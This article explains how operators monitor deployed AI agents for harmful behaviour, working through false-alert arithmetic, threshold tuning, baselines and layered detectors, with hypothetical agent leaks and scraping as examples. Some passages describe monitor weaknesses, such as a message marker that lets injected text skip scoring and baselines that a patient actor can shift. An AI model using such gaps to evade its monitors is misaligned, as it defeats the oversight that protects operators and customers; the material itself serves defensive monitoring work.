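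A second check on each flagged run can remove many false alerts if it makes different mistakes from the judge. If it had the same error rates as the judge but its errors were completely independent, it would cut the 560 false alerts to 31 and raise precision to 2.8%, while recall would fall to 91%. But two language models may both misclassify the same harmless command. If the second check confirmed half of the false alerts, 280 would remain and precision would be only 0.3%. The most useful second check probably draws on different evidence, such as whether the customer asked for the email.

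### Many tests at once

A false-positive rate applies to each test, and a company with many agents runs many tests. With 500 agents, 20 measures for each and a new window every hour, the detector performs 500 × 20 × 24 = 240,000 tests a day. Even with normally distributed measures and exact baselines, three-sigma limits would produce 240,000 × 0.0027 = 648 false alerts on a day when nothing has gone wrong. Each agent is tested 480 times a day, and if the tests are independent, only 27% of healthy agents will have no alerts that day.

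Real measures aren't independent, since calls, tokens and durations tend to rise together. This makes false alerts arrive in bunches, but the average stays at 648 a day. Computing each baseline from only 30 past readings raises the average to more than 1,400 a day.

The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alert in a day below 5%, each test can have a false-positive rate of 0.05/240,000, or about one in five million. For normally distributed measures, this puts the limits at 5.2 standard deviations. The table shows what wider limits cost, using a real problem that raises a measure by four standard deviations for one hour:

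| Limit, in standard deviations | False alerts a day | Chance of detecting the problem |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 648 | 84% |
| 4.1 | 10 | 46% |
| 4.6 | 1 | 27% |
| 5.2 | 0.05 | 12% |

For the support agent, the widest of these limits is about 82 calls in the busiest hour. With that limit, the retry loop in case A would still trigger an alert. With a fixed baseline, the first alert in case C would come on day 9 instead of day 5. Case D, with 90 calls, would still be a false positive.

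The correction also depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the normal curve is least reliable. In the earlier lognormal example of token counts, about 0.5% of harmless runs still exceed 5.2 standard deviations, compared with about one in ten million under a normal distribution. An operator who applied the correction as is to measures like that would get over a thousand false alerts a day from 240,000 tests. Setting a limit this strict from past records alone would take millions of harmless readings.

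A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of alerts that are false. It uses each reading's p-value, the chance that a harmless reading would be at least that far from the mean:

1. Sort the day's 240,000 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share of false alerts to tolerate, say 10%, and compare the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.10/240,000.
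3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is below this limit, and issue alerts for the first k readings.

If only one reading is abnormal, it must be about 5.1 standard deviations from the mean to raise an alert, which makes the procedure nearly as strict as Bonferroni's correction. If an update disturbs 200 readings at once, the limit falls to about 3.9. The procedure helps most when many readings are abnormal at once, which is when an operator is likely to notice anyway. It also counts an alert as correct whenever the baseline no longer describes the reading, so an alert on the harmless surge in case D would count as correct.

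A simpler option is to run fewer tests. With five measures instead of 20, three-sigma limits produce 162 false alerts a day, and testing all 20 measures once a day produces 27. But one of the dropped measures could be the number of new recipients, the only sign of the leak in case B. A daily test could also report the leak almost a day late, or miss a short burst of calls that is too small to stand out in the day's total.

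### Requiring several signals

The detector can also keep the three-sigma limits and issue an alert only when at least two of an agent's 20 measures cross their limits in the same hour. If the measures are independent, the chance of this is 0.13% per agent per hour, which gives about 16 false alerts a day instead of 648. Requiring three measures reduces false alerts to about one every four days.

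Overlapping measures undo much of this improvement, as overlapping rules do in a weighted sum. If the 20 measures are ten pairs that always move together, every chance threshold crossing counts as two signals, and the operator gets about 320 false alerts a day. Two signals are much stronger evidence when they come from different sources, such as a tool the agent has never used and a recipient it has never written to.

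Requiring two signals also lowers recall. If a harmful run has an independent 80% chance of exceeding the limit on each of two measures, alerting on either measure catches 96% of such runs, while requiring both catches 64%. A two-signal detector will always miss behaviour that produces only one signal. Case E may be an example, if its only sign in the telemetry is the first use of the payroll tool.

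*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates 51 days at an invented company and contains 2,904 records, 96.4% of them noise. Three employees cause harm. Jordan accidentally includes a password or similar secret in a code change, Tasha is disgruntled and reads other departments' work, and Jax steals data. In the first stage of the test, a language model reads seven days of records at a time and escalates anyone who shows at least two warning signs. Jordan shows only one, so this stage will miss him however capable the model is. Flynt's remedy is a separate scanner that flags exposed credentials after a single match. The main results score the models only on Tasha and Jax.

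Ten language models took the test, and two of them show how a summary score can conceal false alerts. After escalating people, each model investigated them and gave a final verdict. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B finished with the same verdicts, naming both guilty employees and one innocent one. Precision was therefore 2/3, recall was 1 and the F1 score was 0.80 for both. But DeepSeek had escalated 3 people and Llama had escalated 41:

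| | DeepSeek v3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 of the final verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People escalated | 3 | 41 |
| Guilty people among them | 2 | 2 |
| F1 of the escalations | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Innocent people flagged in a clean period, of 48 | 1 | 39 |

If human analysts had done the investigations, the second model would have given them nearly 14 times as much work for the same result. Flynt concludes that benchmarks should report the false-positive rate on clean data alongside F1, which seems right. The ranking of the models is less certain, because there are only two guilty people, so one changed verdict can move F1 from 0.80 to 1.0. Even DeepSeek's rate of 1 in 48 would mean about 200 false escalations in a company with 10,000 innocent employees.

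### Wrong alarms and harmless ones

The innocent employee in those verdicts was Chris. Jax had tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account from an unfamiliar device. Escalating the account was correct because an intruder had used it. Eight of the ten models treated Chris as a suspect, while the other two cleared him because his normal sessions had continued on his usual device. An alert can therefore identify a real incident but blame the wrong person. The same question of who is responsible arises with agents when an attacker's instructions in an email cause an agent to leak data.

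The definition of a false positive used so far, an alert on behaviour that needed no action, covers two situations. In the first, the alert is wrong, as when a harmless count crosses the limit by chance or a text pattern matches a comment that only mentions a password. In the second, the alert correctly identifies unusual behaviour that turns out to be harmless. In case D, the support agent did make far more calls than usual, but an analyst who checked would find customers with ordinary quarter-end questions. Security teams often call this second kind a benign positive.

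Operators should record chance alarms and benign positives separately because they need different remedies. Wider limits and corrections for multiple tests reduce chance alarms, but a harmless surge will cross almost any limit that is still useful. Identifying the surge as harmless requires context, such as the number of calls per run or the date. A benign positive can also be worth investigating. If an employee had asked the agent in case E to read the payroll files, the reads might need no action, but operators would still learn from the alert that a support agent has access to the payroll.

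As a rough check, the operator can compare the number of alerts with the number expected by chance. If 240,000 daily tests produce 2,000 alerts, chance explains about a third of them, provided the measures are close to normal and the baselines are accurate. The rest must come from unsuitable baselines, harmless changes or real problems. To find out which, someone has to read a sample of the false positives and record why each occurred. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, similarly argues that false positives deserve the same depth of analysis as true ones.

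### What happens to the alerts

In a large company, alerts usually go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that decides which ones need a response. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) studied how SOC analysts regard their alarms. Because the study is qualitative, it is better evidence of analysts' experience than of how many alarms are false, and the 99% in its title shouldn't be used as an industry average. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions. That favours alerts that show the matched rule or the unusual tool over alerts that show only a z-score.

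In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC, and asked whether each one indicated a true security problem and why. Their decisions were correct in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. Twelve people at one SOC are too few for a precise estimate, and explaining a decision to a researcher differs from making it at work. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an analyst's verdict as the truth when measuring precision.

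Even with this level of accuracy, most of the alerts an analyst confirms can be false when nearly all alerts are false. Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 alerts with a precision of 1.7% and is right 83% of the time about both real and false alerts, which the study doesn't establish. The analyst would confirm 14 of the 17 real alerts and 167 of the 983 false ones, so only about 8% of the confirmed alerts would be real.

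Analysts also have limited time. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the LLM judge in the first table produces about 560 alerts a day, which would take 93 hours to review at ten minutes each. An analyst working eight hours can open 48 of them. If the analyst opens them in random order, those 48 include the day's one real problem about one time in twelve, so the detector's 95% recall becomes 8% in practice. A detector with only 60% recall and a 0.4% false-positive rate would produce about 40 alerts a day. The analyst could open all of them and would see the real problem on three days out of five.

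This calculation assumes that the analyst reads the 48th alert as carefully as the first. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false. It would lower the 8% further, and it could affect the shorter list too, since 39 or 40 of its 40 alerts are false.

A survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural detection, suggests that false positives are a problem for security teams. The company surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew, and 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to expanding their use of baselines. Just over half said their organisations typically needed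 at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. That figure covers anomalies of every kind and measures elapsed time, which can be longer than the time an analyst spends working on the alert.

A vendor that sells a solution to this problem collected these opinions, and some of them are hard to reconcile. In IT Brew's account, 87% said their baselining was "mostly or comprehensively operationalized". Yet Help Net Security reports that only about half had baselines for agents, and that nearly half rated their organisations "not at all effective" at maintaining them, while about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective. Respondents may have split so sharply because they had different ideas of what an agent baseline is. The published accounts don't give a false-positive rate for any detector.

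Figures from companies that run agents would be better evidence, but the available ones mostly give the number of alerts rather than how many were false. A Salesforce engineering post about an AI agent that triages security threats mentions several hundred alerts a day. The alerts came from across the company's security operations, which cover employees, infrastructure and production systems, so they don't show how often agent telemetry triggers an alert.

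*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) is a conference talk specifically about agents by two Salesforce security data scientists. The numbers in the title work out to one alert per 60,000 prompts. If both numbers cover the same period, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.002% per prompt even if all 30 alerts were false. That is far below the judge's 5.6% per run, though a prompt is a smaller unit than a run.

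A low alert count doesn't show a detector's precision or how many attacks it missed. Third-party notes on *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* include neither figure and describe the scoring of past alerts as still in progress. According to the notes, the speakers advised tuning a detector until it produces the desired number of alerts. If Salesforce did this, the total of 30 partly reflects how many alerts its analysts were willing to handle.

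## How are thresholds, weights and baselines tuned?

An operator tunes a detector by adjusting the points for each rule, the alert threshold and the records behind each baseline. Any of these changes can create false alerts or hide real ones, so it is safest to try them first where they can't interrupt anyone:

1. Set the most recent month of traces aside. Replay the older ones through the detector, including every known incident, and count the alerts.
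2. Run the detector silently beside live traffic, so that it scores each run and stores the result but alerts nobody.
3. Set the threshold, based on what errors cost or on how many alerts the analysts can review.
4. Switch on the alerts, and have analysts record whether each one was a real problem, a chance alarm or a benign positive.
5. Revise the rules, weights and baselines.
6. Test the revised detector on the month that played no part in the tuning.

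If the last test leads to another revision, that month has become tuning data too, and the next test needs newer runs.

A silent trial can expose problems that a replay misses, such as an attribute that reaches the database too late for the detector to use. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) describes an open-source monitor for payment agents with an "observe" mode for this purpose. This mode scores each action without interfering and saves the traces for building a baseline later. Someone still has to read the highest-scoring runs during the trial, because a leak is just as damaging while alerts are off.

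AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before setting thresholds. Its reason, given in *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, is that detectors with too little history produce false positives, which erode confidence in the whole system. The recommendation is reasonable for daily counts, because the false-positive rate of a three-sigma test on normally distributed data falls from about 3% after one week to under 1% after four.

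The test on fresh data matters because a threshold may behave quite differently there. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use a language model's activations to predict whether an agent will obey instructions hidden in a tool's output. Two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Another had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many far too loose to use.

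A threshold can also be so high that a detector never issues an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports on 48 trained versions of a detector that warns of failing runs, each with a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs. On the test data, 25 of the 48 never issued an alert. Their scores had only a few levels, and so many successful runs reached the top level that flagging those runs would have exceeded the 10% limit. Rule sets have the same weakness. If 2% of harmless hours score exactly 60 points and almost none score more, the operator can flag about 2% of them or almost none, but not 1%.

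*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) finds that calibrating one threshold on one signal is simple and effective, but that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor works. For example, no threshold on the number of calls will detect the emailed record in case B.

### Setting the threshold by cost

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the cost of a false alert with the cost of a miss. Suppose a run has a probability p of being harmful. If the detector issues an alert, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alert. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

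p ≥ cost of a false alert / (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a probability threshold for alerts from the cost of each kind of error. The threshold is the cost of a false alert divided by the combined cost of a false alert and a missed leak. If a false alert costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed leak costs $20,000, the threshold is 20/20,020, or about 0.1%. At that probability, the operator pays for about 1,000 reviews to prevent one leak and breaks even, so an alert just above the threshold can be worth sending even though it is almost certainly false.

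The cost of a miss should include only what an alert could have saved. In case B, the customer's record leaves the company before anyone reads the alert. If a quick response saves $5,000 of the $20,000, the threshold rises to 20/5,020, or 0.4%. Elkan warns that people easily write down contradictory costs because they measure from different starting points.

The rule also requires a real probability, which many detectors don't provide. A classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad runs will greatly overestimate the probability that a live run is bad. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the classifier's odds by the odds of a bad run in live traffic, then dividing by the odds of a bad run in the training data. If one live run in 10,000 is bad, a run that this classifier rates at 50% has a true probability of 0.01%. To alert at a true probability of 0.1%, the operator should set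 the classifier's threshold at 91%. The correction assumes that good runs and bad runs each look the same in live traffic as in training.

Rule points can be converted in the same way if they are logarithms of likelihood ratios. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a run needs a combined likelihood ratio of 10 to reach a probability of 0.1%, so the threshold is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3 points. But overlapping rules make the total too high. Elkan notes that methods that treat evidence as independent tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, though they often rank cases correctly.

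When only the ranking is reliable, the operator can find the threshold by trial. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe a method that tries different cutoffs on labelled examples and keeps the one with the lowest total cost, using cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data) to check the choice. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewed runs, the detector produced 49 false alerts and 4 misses. At the prices above, the false alerts cost $980 and the misses cost $80,000. Reviewing all 1,000 runs would cost about $20,000, so on these figures the cheapest policy is to review every run without a detector.

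The same arithmetic gives the opposite answer for small payments. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's production data was $0.007, and they assume that a review costs $1. If an alert can save at most the payment itself, a review makes sense only when the probability of fraud is above 99%. They conclude that people should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than review each payment. In their cost model, running the detector costs more than the payments it protects when the median payment is $0.05, but only 30% of their value when the median is $0.50.

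### Setting the threshold by capacity

Few companies can review every run, so most operators have to start from the number of alerts their analysts can handle. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily runs are bad and the analysts can review 40 runs a day. If the detector catches all 10 bad runs and the analysts use all 40 reviews, the other 30 alerts are false positives. Precision is then 10/40, or 25%, the highest possible when every review is used. The false-positive rate has to be 30/9,990, or 0.3%, far below the 5.6% of the LLM judge that Felicia and colleagues tested.

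If analysts can review 40 runs a day, the simplest method is to send them the 40 highest-scoring runs. This fills their day even when nothing has gone wrong, and on a day with 60 real problems it leaves at least 20 unread. With a fixed threshold, the number of alerts rises and falls with the evidence, so the average has to be below 40 to leave room for busy days. If alerts arrive independently at an average of 40 a day, they exceed the analysts' capacity on nearly half of all days. At an average of 30, they exceed it on about 3% of days. Real alerts arrive in bunches, so the operator may need an average below 30.

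The false-alarm limit should apply to the detector's final decision, after it has combined its signals. Srivastava and Paul found that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of harmless traffic, together sent 47% of it to review. False alarms also add up within a run. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps, so a detector that scores steps needs a threshold based on the highest score in each run.

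Allowing more false alerts doesn't always catch more attacks. When Srivastava and Paul allowed their detectors to flag 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of harmless sessions, recall was 26%, 44%, 44% and 69%, with no gain between 5% and 10%. The attacks were synthetic and came from a company that builds such detectors, so an operator should measure recall at each false-alert rate on its own traces before deciding how many analysts to hire.

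The cost threshold also helps with that decision. If the fortieth alert of the day still has a 2% chance of being a $20,000 leak, reviewing it is worth about $400 and costs $20. The next few alerts are probably worth reviewing too, and the operator is losing money by stopping at 40.

Sending reviewers more alerts than they can handle may let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the monitor sent this reviewer 64% of the 125 actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent all of them. Turan assumed the fatigue and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible. The best share of actions to send depends on how quickly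 real reviewers tire.

Some alerts don't need an analyst. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends automated investigation for performance anomalies, human review for behavioural anomalies, and immediate escalation for security anomalies. A program could stop the retry loop in case A, leaving analysts more time for cases like B and E. For cost measures, AWS also suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. On normally distributed data, the warning threshold flags 4.6% of harmless readings, 17 times as many as the critical threshold. A company that runs 240,000 tests a day would get almost 11,000 warnings a day, which should go to a dashboard rather than a queue for someone to review.

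### How much data a claim needs

The earlier figure of 30,000 clean runs comes from a general bound. After n independent harmless runs without a false alert, an operator can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Drug-safety teams use the same bound for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

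| Harmless runs without a false alert | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Srivastava and Paul follow this practice. One of their detectors raised no false alerts on 80 harmless texts, and they report its false-alert rate as at most 3.8% rather than zero.

Collecting 30,000 runs takes three days for a company with 10,000 runs a day, but two months for an agent with 500. One false alert during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and two raise it to 63,000. Only flagged runs can be false alerts, so an analyst can check those and ignore the rest, provided that few of the unflagged runs are bad.

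The bound also applies to a threshold set at the highest score among n harmless runs. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available. A threshold at their highest score could only guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 12%, so Gao set no threshold for the 10% target. The guarantee covers only the choice of threshold. If the operator has also rewritten rules to silence false alerts in those same runs, the lack of alerts in them is very weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

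The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. Thirty thousand runs of the same nightly job are closer to one observation than to 30,000. The result applies only to the kind of traffic in the test, so a new product or customer group can invalidate it.

Measuring recall requires known bad runs, which are harder to obtain. If a detector catches 20 out of 20 independent bad runs, its recall is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Showing that recall is at least 95%, with the same confidence, requires 59 such runs without a miss.

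### Weights fitted to a few incidents

Most operators have far fewer than 59 incidents to tune with, and small samples contain coincidences. Suppose the company has had five leaks, and its telemetry records 30 irrelevant attributes, each present in half of all runs. There is a 61% chance that at least one of them appears in all five leaks. If one does, a program that fits weights to those leaks will probably give it points.

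An operator can guard against overfitting by keeping the weights simple and testing them on incidents they weren't fitted to. To do this, the operator can leave out one incident at a time, refit the weights on the others and check whether the detector still catches the missing one. The operator has to leave out all runs from the same incident together, since they may be nearly identical.

In *Nautilus Compass*, Chunxiao Wang (2026) is unusually open about how tuning can inflate a result. Nautilus Compass monitors coding agents by comparing each prompt with example sentences that describe good habits or known mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.84 on 100 invented prompts. Wang then rewrote ten of the misclassified prompts as new examples of mistakes and tested again on the same 100 prompts, and the AUROC rose to 0.92. Wang warns that the higher figure isn't an estimate of how well the system would do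 on new prompts. In the paper's summary, Wang reports 0.83 for a separate set of real prompts, but writes in a later section that the results for that set are still to come.

Nautilus Compass also adjusts weights from users' feedback. Each false alarm multiplies the weight of the example that caused it by 0.7, and each correct alert multiplies it by 1.1. An example has to be right about 79% of the time to keep its weight, and nine false alarms with no correct alerts lower the weight from 1 to the minimum of 0.05. That requirement is far too strict for rare harms. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a rule with a likelihood ratio of 20 has a precision of only 0.2%, so its weight would fall to the minimum even though its hits are good evidence. Updating the likelihood ratio instead would avoid this, because the ratio doesn't depend on the base rate.

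Before new weights take effect, the system checks that they raise the AUROC by more than 0.005. This check is sensible, but it uses the same kind of small test set. With 50 good and 50 bad prompts, a gain of 0.005 means about 13 of the 2,500 good-bad pairs changed order.

### Exemptions

The quickest way to stop a recurring false alert is to exempt whatever caused it. An exemption for a weekly archive job may be justified, but the operator rarely has a reason to revisit it, and exemptions accumulate. If 50 exemptions each hide an independent 1% of bad runs, together they hide about 40%.

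Many of Nautilus Compass's false alerts came from messages that the agent's own software had inserted into the conversation, such as notifications that a task had finished. These messages contained technical words that resembled the system's examples of mistakes. Wang exempted them by adding a filter that skips scoring when it finds a marker such messages carry, and estimates that this removed 80% of false alerts in sessions from the project's own use. If precision had been 2% before, and the filter hid no real problems, precision would now be about 9%.

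The 80% is an estimate without published counts, made when the users were the developers and people in a small private deployment. Wang also doesn't report how many real problems the filter skipped. A notification can include tool output, where an attacker might hide instructions. If the filter checks only for the marker's text, anyone who can insert that text into a message can prevent the message from being scored.

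A safer design has the agent's software record the source of each message in a separate field that the message can't change. The detector could also keep scoring exempt messages without sending alerts, so an analyst can review a sample of the high-scoring ones. Every exemption should name one job or address, have an owner and expire after a few months. Before renewing an exemption, the operator can replay past incidents and count how many it would have hidden.

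Nautilus Compass has a second, less visible kind of exemption. When a user marks an alert as false, the system adds the prompt to its examples of good behaviour. This makes similar prompts less likely to cause an alert, including harmful ones that use the same words.

### Runs that nobody reviews

If analysts review only flagged runs, tuning can reduce false alerts but can't reveal what the detector misses. For example, if the rule set never flags payroll reads, analysts will never give a verdict on one. Precision may keep improving while case E goes unnoticed.

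Operators should therefore have analysts review a random sample of unflagged runs. This finds common failures reliably but can miss rare harms. If 5% of unflagged runs fail, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 failures. But if an analyst reads ten random runs a day for a month and finds nothing wrong, the share of unflagged runs that are bad is probably below 1%. At 10,000 unflagged runs a day, that could still mean nearly 100 bad runs daily.

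Sampling more heavily where harm is likely helps a good deal. Suppose 200 runs a day send email outside the company. If the analyst draws the 300 runs from this group and finds no leaks, the upper limit for the group is about 2 leaks a day. The operator should still sample a few runs from everywhere else, in case harm occurs where nobody expected it. To estimate the total, each bad run in the sample must count as the number of runs it represents, so one found in a 1-in-100 sample counts as 100.

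For the rarest harms, the operator can plant test cases. A tester might have a copy of the support agent email an invented customer's record to an address the company owns, then check whether an alert reaches an analyst. Unlike a replay, this tests the whole chain, from the instrumentation to the person on duty. Planted runs need a label so that the operator can keep them out of the baseline, but the detector must not be able to read that label.

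Planted cases can easily be too obvious to test a detector well. Srivastava and Paul avoided this by making their artificial fraud overlap with honest behaviour. Their dishonest sellers charge 15% to 70% above the quoted price, while 14.6% of honest purchases also cost at least 15% more than quoted. The detector caught only 3% of the dishonest overcharges. If honest sellers had always charged the quoted price, a limit just above it would have caught them all.

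Analysts can also misjudge these runs. It helps to have two people review some of them separately, since a rule tuned to one person's verdicts may reproduce that person's mistakes.

### Baselines that absorb bad behaviour

A baseline has to follow legitimate changes, but each update can also make bad behaviour look normal. AWS recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day. The objection is fair, but a seven-day rolling baseline never flags the growing copies in case C.

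CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, lets users set how quickly its baselines adapt. According to AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration*, faster adaptation follows changing workloads sooner but makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal. A seller acting in bad faith can exploit this. Srivastava and Paul point out that a patient seller can shift an agent's baseline, presumably by raising prices a little at a time.

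A simple remedy is to require a person to approve large updates, such as any that move the average by more than one standard deviation. In case C, the first weekly update would move the average from 40 calls to 60, or 2.5 of the original standard deviations, so someone would notice the growth within a week. Each update should be compared with the last baseline that a person approved, because otherwise a series of small updates can add up to a large one that no one sees.

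Operators should also exclude known incidents from the history. AWS's *Create a CloudWatch alarm based on anomaly detection* calls it "critical" to exclude unusual events such as outages, deployments and holidays. This is right for outages, but excluding holidays causes the same problem as deleting quarter-end surges. An AWS blog post says the model trains on at most two weeks of data, so it couldn't learn a quarterly pattern even if the surges were left in. For predictable surges, the operator needs a separate calendar or a measure such as calls per run.

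### New agents and changed models

A new model, prompt or tool can make an old baseline wrong within minutes. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against treating prompt changes as low-risk just because they involve no code. In an invented example from AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management*, a prompt update accidentally removes a support agent's instruction to escalate unresolved issues, a model upgrade changes how the agent interprets "escalate", and tickets disappear unnoticed until users complain. Such a failure might barely change call counts, so a baseline built on them could miss it.

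The operator should first record the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every run, along with the time of each release. The detector should have a version number too. Otherwise, if alerts halve, nobody can tell whether the agent improved or someone raised a threshold.

The second step is to keep the old baseline and compare the new version with it. AWS recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a new version first and tracking its measures separately. The comparison should use calls per run, because a version with a tenth of the traffic makes about a tenth of the total calls. Suppose the old version averages 6 calls per run with a standard deviation of 3, and the new one averages 8 over its first 50 runs. The standard error of the new average is 3/√50, or 0.42 calls, so a difference of 2 is very unlikely to be chance. An analyst then has to check whether the extra calls are useful.

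AWS also advises teams to designate a known good version rather than assume the previous one was good, since it may be only an hour old. The same advice suits baselines, because an operator who compares each release only with the one before could miss a gradual decline over ten releases.

Until the new version has enough runs for its own baseline, the operator has to rely on rules and on comparisons with similar agents. A baseline for calls per run may take only a day to build, but one for daily totals takes weeks. A multiple of the average is a reasonable temporary limit because it doesn't require a standard deviation. AWS suggests starting limits of three times the usual rate of tool calls and five times the average tokens per session. For the support agent, a limit of three times the average, or 120 calls, would catch the retry loop in case A and correctly ignore the surge in case D, but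 it wouldn't flag case C until day 17.

A new agent has no average either. Srivastava and Paul note that a monitor can safely block a payment when information about the request is missing, but not when history is missing, because every new customer lacks history. The operator can borrow limits from similar agents. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic limits cause false alarms or missed anomalies, and suggests metrics for each type of agent. For a support agent, these include outgoing emails and lookups across different customers, which are more relevant to cases B and C than the number of calls.

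Providers may also update a model between the operator's own releases. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends scheduled "canary" evaluations to catch the resulting changes in behaviour before customers do. The operator gives the agent the same set of tasks every day and compares the results. If the results change on a day with no release, the operator should also repeat the planted tests. Detectors that worked on the old model may not work as well on the new one, as the differences between models in Ma and colleagues' tests suggest.

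## How do deployed systems combine rules and baselines?

No single detector gets all five cases right, but an operator can run several together. A common arrangement has four layers:

1. Hard rules cover forbidden acts, such as using a tool that isn't on the agent's approved list. They check every call and can block it or alert someone immediately.
2. Cheap statistics score every run on measures such as the number of calls or how rarely the agent has used a tool.
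3. An LLM judge reads the runs that the statistics flag, including messages and arguments, and gives a verdict with reasons.
4. A person investigates whatever the judge passes on.

The main reason for this order is cost. If a judge costs 10 cents per run, judging 10,000 runs a day costs $1,000, while judging only the 200 flagged ones costs $20.

The judge helps most with alerts like the one in case D. The statistics flag the quarter-end surge, and the judge can read the conversations, find ordinary customer questions and close the alert. If the statistics only count calls, the judge never receives the run with the emailed record in case B, so a hard rule has to catch it.

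### What each filter loses

A harmful run reaches a final verdict only if every filter passes it on, so the recall of the whole chain is a product:

recall = R₁ × R₂ × R₃

where each R is the share of harmful runs reaching a layer that the layer passes on. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily runs are harmful and the layers have these invented rates:

| Layer | Harmful runs passed on | Harmful runs left | Harmless runs passed on | Harmless runs left |
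|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statistics | 60% | 6.0 | 2% | 200 |
| LLM judge | 90% | 5.4 | 10% | 20 |
| Person | 90% | 4.9 | 10% | 2 |

About 70% of the confirmed alerts are right, but the chain misses half of the harmful runs. The first layer didn't flag most of those, so nobody read them. A perfect judge would raise overall recall only from 49% to 54%, because it sees only the runs that the first layer flags. Raising the first layer's recall from 60% to 80% would bring overall recall to 65%. If that meant flagging 5% of harmless runs instead of 2%, the judge would read about 510 runs a day instead of 206, and the person would receive 57 instead of 25.

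Felicia and colleagues published some evidence of this loss. In their test, using patterns and then the judge caught fewer rogue runs than using the judge alone.

An operator can't assume that a judge's error rates from a published test will apply, because in this arrangement the judge reads only statistically unusual runs. Harmless runs in that group probably look more suspicious than ordinary ones, so the judge may flag a larger share of them. The harmful runs may be blatant and easier to recognise.

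Detectors running in parallel miss fewer harmful runs than detectors in a chain. If hard rules alert someone directly and lead to a correct verdict on 30% of harmful runs, independently of the other layers, the combined miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates. The chain misses 51% and the rules miss 70%, so together they miss 36%, and recall rises from 49% to 64%. This is a good reason to send a hard rule's alert without waiting for the statistics or the judge to confirm it.

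The operator can also send the judge a random 5% of the runs that the statistics did not flag. At the rates above, this would more than triple the judge's workload and find one extra harmful run every five or six days. This is an inefficient way to catch harm, but it gives the operator an idea of what the first layer misses.

### Google's three layers

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, uses a similar design. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers that use OpenTelemetry logs and traces. First, statistical tests and small machine-learning models flag unusual sessions. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters when a case needs closer study.

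Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails and the agent breaks no explicit policy. The first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The second analyzes the exchange and identifies systematic scraping, the bulk copying of data. The resulting alert has "critical" severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

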